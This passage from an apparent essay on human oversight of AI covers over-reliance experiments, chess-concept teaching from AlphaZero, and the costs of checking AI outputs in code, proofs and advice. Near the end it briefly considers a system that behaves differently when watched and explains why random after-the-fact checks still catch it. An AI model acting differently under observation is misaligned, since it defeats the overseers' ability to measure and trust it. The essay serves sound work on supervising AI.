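| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 percent, but hardly changed their overall accuracy. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72 percent of the time without forcing and about 67 percent with it. Forcing would then improve accuracy only if the AI erred more than about 21 percent of the time, and would lower it by more than 4 points if the AI erred 2 percent of the time. These are rough estimates, because the drop from 72 to 67 may be partly chance, but forcing clearly helps only when the AI errs fairly often.

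The benefit when the AI was wrong was clear only for people who enjoy thinking hard. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. It also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. Withholding information to make people think can also make the answer harder to check. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people finding the shortest path through a network or correcting a text relied less on wrong suggestions when they saw part of an explanation, and even less when they saw all of it.

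Srinivasan and Thomason had an AI give reasons for its answer only when a participant's trust was 4 or less out of 10, and reasons it might be wrong only when trust was above 8. The supporting reasons cut under-reliance by 13 to 31 percent in the low-trust cases, and the counterarguments cut over-reliance by 10 to 23 percent in the high-trust cases. People's accuracy improved in both. Giving the same kind of reasons regardless of trust worked less well, and always giving supporting reasons made the participants who were doctors less accurate.

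A ten-second pause before people could accept the answer also helped when trust was high, but a message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

This method depends on knowing how much each person trusts the AI. The researchers relied on participants' own ratings because they could not estimate trust well enough from behaviour alone. A lawyer using a chatbot gives no such ratings and seldom learns the right answer straight away. It would also be unwise to let a system under suspicion decide when to argue for its own answers, so a separate program should make that decision.

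### Teaching grandmasters to see what the engine sees

Schut and colleagues tried to improve the observer's understanding by extracting ideas from AlphaZero and teaching them to four chess grandmasters, all former or current world champions. They started from AlphaZero's search, which produces a preferred line of play and some inferior ones. In the network's internal numbers, they looked for a pattern that was stronger along the preferred line. If *z*<sup>+</sup> stands for those numbers in the preferred line at step *t* and *z*<sup>−</sup> for the same numbers in an inferior line, they solved

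$$\min\lVert v\rVert_1\quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ at every step } t$$

The vector *v* represents the concept, and minimising its size keeps the concept simple. The researchers then kept only concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The teachability test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

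The grandmasters solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 points |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 points |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 6 points |

The last gain should be 9 points, since 7 of 15 is 47 percent and 6 of 16 is 38 percent. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3 for that pattern of gains and losses, so the result is less certain than reported but still suggests a real improvement.

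It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. The experiment had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that seeing the solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. The researchers also treated AlphaZero's choice as the right answer, so the experiment measured agreement with the engine.

An overseer needs to notice the engine's mistakes as well as agree with its good moves. The expert in our earlier example found 5 percent of good moves odd and 60 percent of bad ones. Suppose training lowers the first figure to 3 percent. If she still finds 60 percent of bad moves odd, the chance that an odd move is bad rises from 20 to 29 percent, which makes her sense of oddness more useful. But if training also gets her used to the engine's mistakes, so that she finds only 40 percent of them odd, the chance is just 21 percent, and she overlooks 12 bad moves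 in 1,000 instead of 8. A better test would include positions where the engine is known to be wrong.

### Code, proofs and advice

Most of these practices depend on replaying a position or finding out the right answer, so they carry over better to some kinds of work than to others:

| Practice | Code | Proofs | Open-ended advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing it out | Run it on many inputs | A formal check does more | Rarely possible |
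| Asking for a refutation | Run both versions | Ask for a counterexample | Gives an argument, not a result |
| Independent second judge | Useful if its blind spots differ | Useful for informal proofs | Useful if people judge well unaided |
| Collecting failures | Useful until the system changes | Useful for misstated theorems | Useful for factual claims |
| Scored log of verdicts | Useful, but some faults take months to appear | Useful when a formal check follows | Only for advice that makes predictions |

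Calibration practices from games carry over well to code because programmers can run it again. If a fault appears on 1 input in 10,000, 30,000 random inputs have a 95 percent chance of triggering it, though the programmer still has to recognise the wrong result. Random inputs are much worse at finding security flaws, because an attacker chooses the input. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives a programmer who accepts code with such flaws as an example of over-reliance.

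A mathematician could log how likely she thinks each of an AI's informal proofs is to be sound, then compare her estimates with the results of formalising the proofs in Lean. This would show her how reliable her doubts are, and she could then correct her estimates for similar proofs that nobody has formalised yet.

Open-ended advice is the hardest case because nobody can replay a career change many times to find out whether a chatbot was right about it. Tesauro warned in 1995 that, outside games, it may not be possible to simulate the whole environment. He gave the example of financial markets, where past data may be limited. Ibrahim and colleagues add that life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgments have no clear standard of correctness, which makes over-reliance harder to detect. An overseer can still score any predictions in the advice. For example, a chatbot that recommends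 opening a café might predict the rent, the time needed for a permit and the number of customers in the first month.

Reading an AI's arguments is a poor substitute for seeing whether its answers were right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions and a chatbot that they knew was right most of the time. Half of them first read the chatbot's arguments for both possible answers, which is the nearest equivalent to asking an engine about one's own move. This helped when the chatbot was wrong but gave no advantage overall. In a second study, people researched the chatbot's answers online and became more confident in them whether they were right or wrong, so the added confidence did not help them tell which answers were right.

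Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot did better than either alone. They think the people probably contributed knowledge the chatbot lacked, an advantage that will shrink as models improve.

Slow results make a log less useful even where there is a right answer. If an overseer has to wait a year to learn whether an output was good, her log describes last year's system. Her own habits may change more slowly, so she can still learn from the log that she is generally too suspicious, but she will need to measure the new system's error rate separately.

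Handicaps, collections of failures and scored logs all depend on the system behaving the same way later, so they are less reliable if it behaves differently when watched. Games offer little experience of this, since KataGo has no information about who is playing it or why. Checks on the output, such as a formal check of a proof, are more reliable. Random checks also still work if the overseer chooses what to check only after the system has delivered everything, and if she can recognise a bad output when she sees one. If 20 of 1,000 outputs are bad and she examines 50 at random, she has a 64 percent chance of picking at least one of the bad ones, however well the system can recognise a test.

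### When checking costs more than it saves

All of this takes time, which may cancel the benefit. Berger and colleagues' method needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often find the most effective kinds of forcing frustrating or cumbersome. The psychologist Giuseppe Riva says in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* that professionals may put up with such obstacles in medicine or law, but that users typically abandon them in routine work, however much they would improve decisions.

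One reply is to check selectively. A pause that appears only when trust is high interrupts people less often than one that always appears. Berger and colleagues suggest having senior staff make the second judgment, since only a minority of cases need one. In their analysis, adding a top performer as the second judge made the weakest group 17 points more accurate than AI advice did.

A check also improves later decisions. As before, the overseer with the log loses 1 unit for each check, 10 for accepting a bad output and 3 for rejecting a good one. If she acts on her uncorrected doubts, she rejects ten outputs, six of them good, and checks five, for a total loss of 23. If she checks all twenty to make the log, she loses 20, which is already less than with her usual habits. If the next twenty are like these and she uses the corrected chances, she checks ten, accepts ten and loses only 10.

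The objection is stronger when checks use more resources. If each check uses 5 units, checking an output is never worthwhile for that output alone, because rejecting it loses at most 3. Checking all twenty uses 100 units, while acting on her uncorrected doubts would lose 33. But the correction saves her about 17 units on every later batch of twenty, so she recovers the extra 67 units after roughly 80 more odd outputs. The log is worth making only if she will see that many before someone replaces the system.
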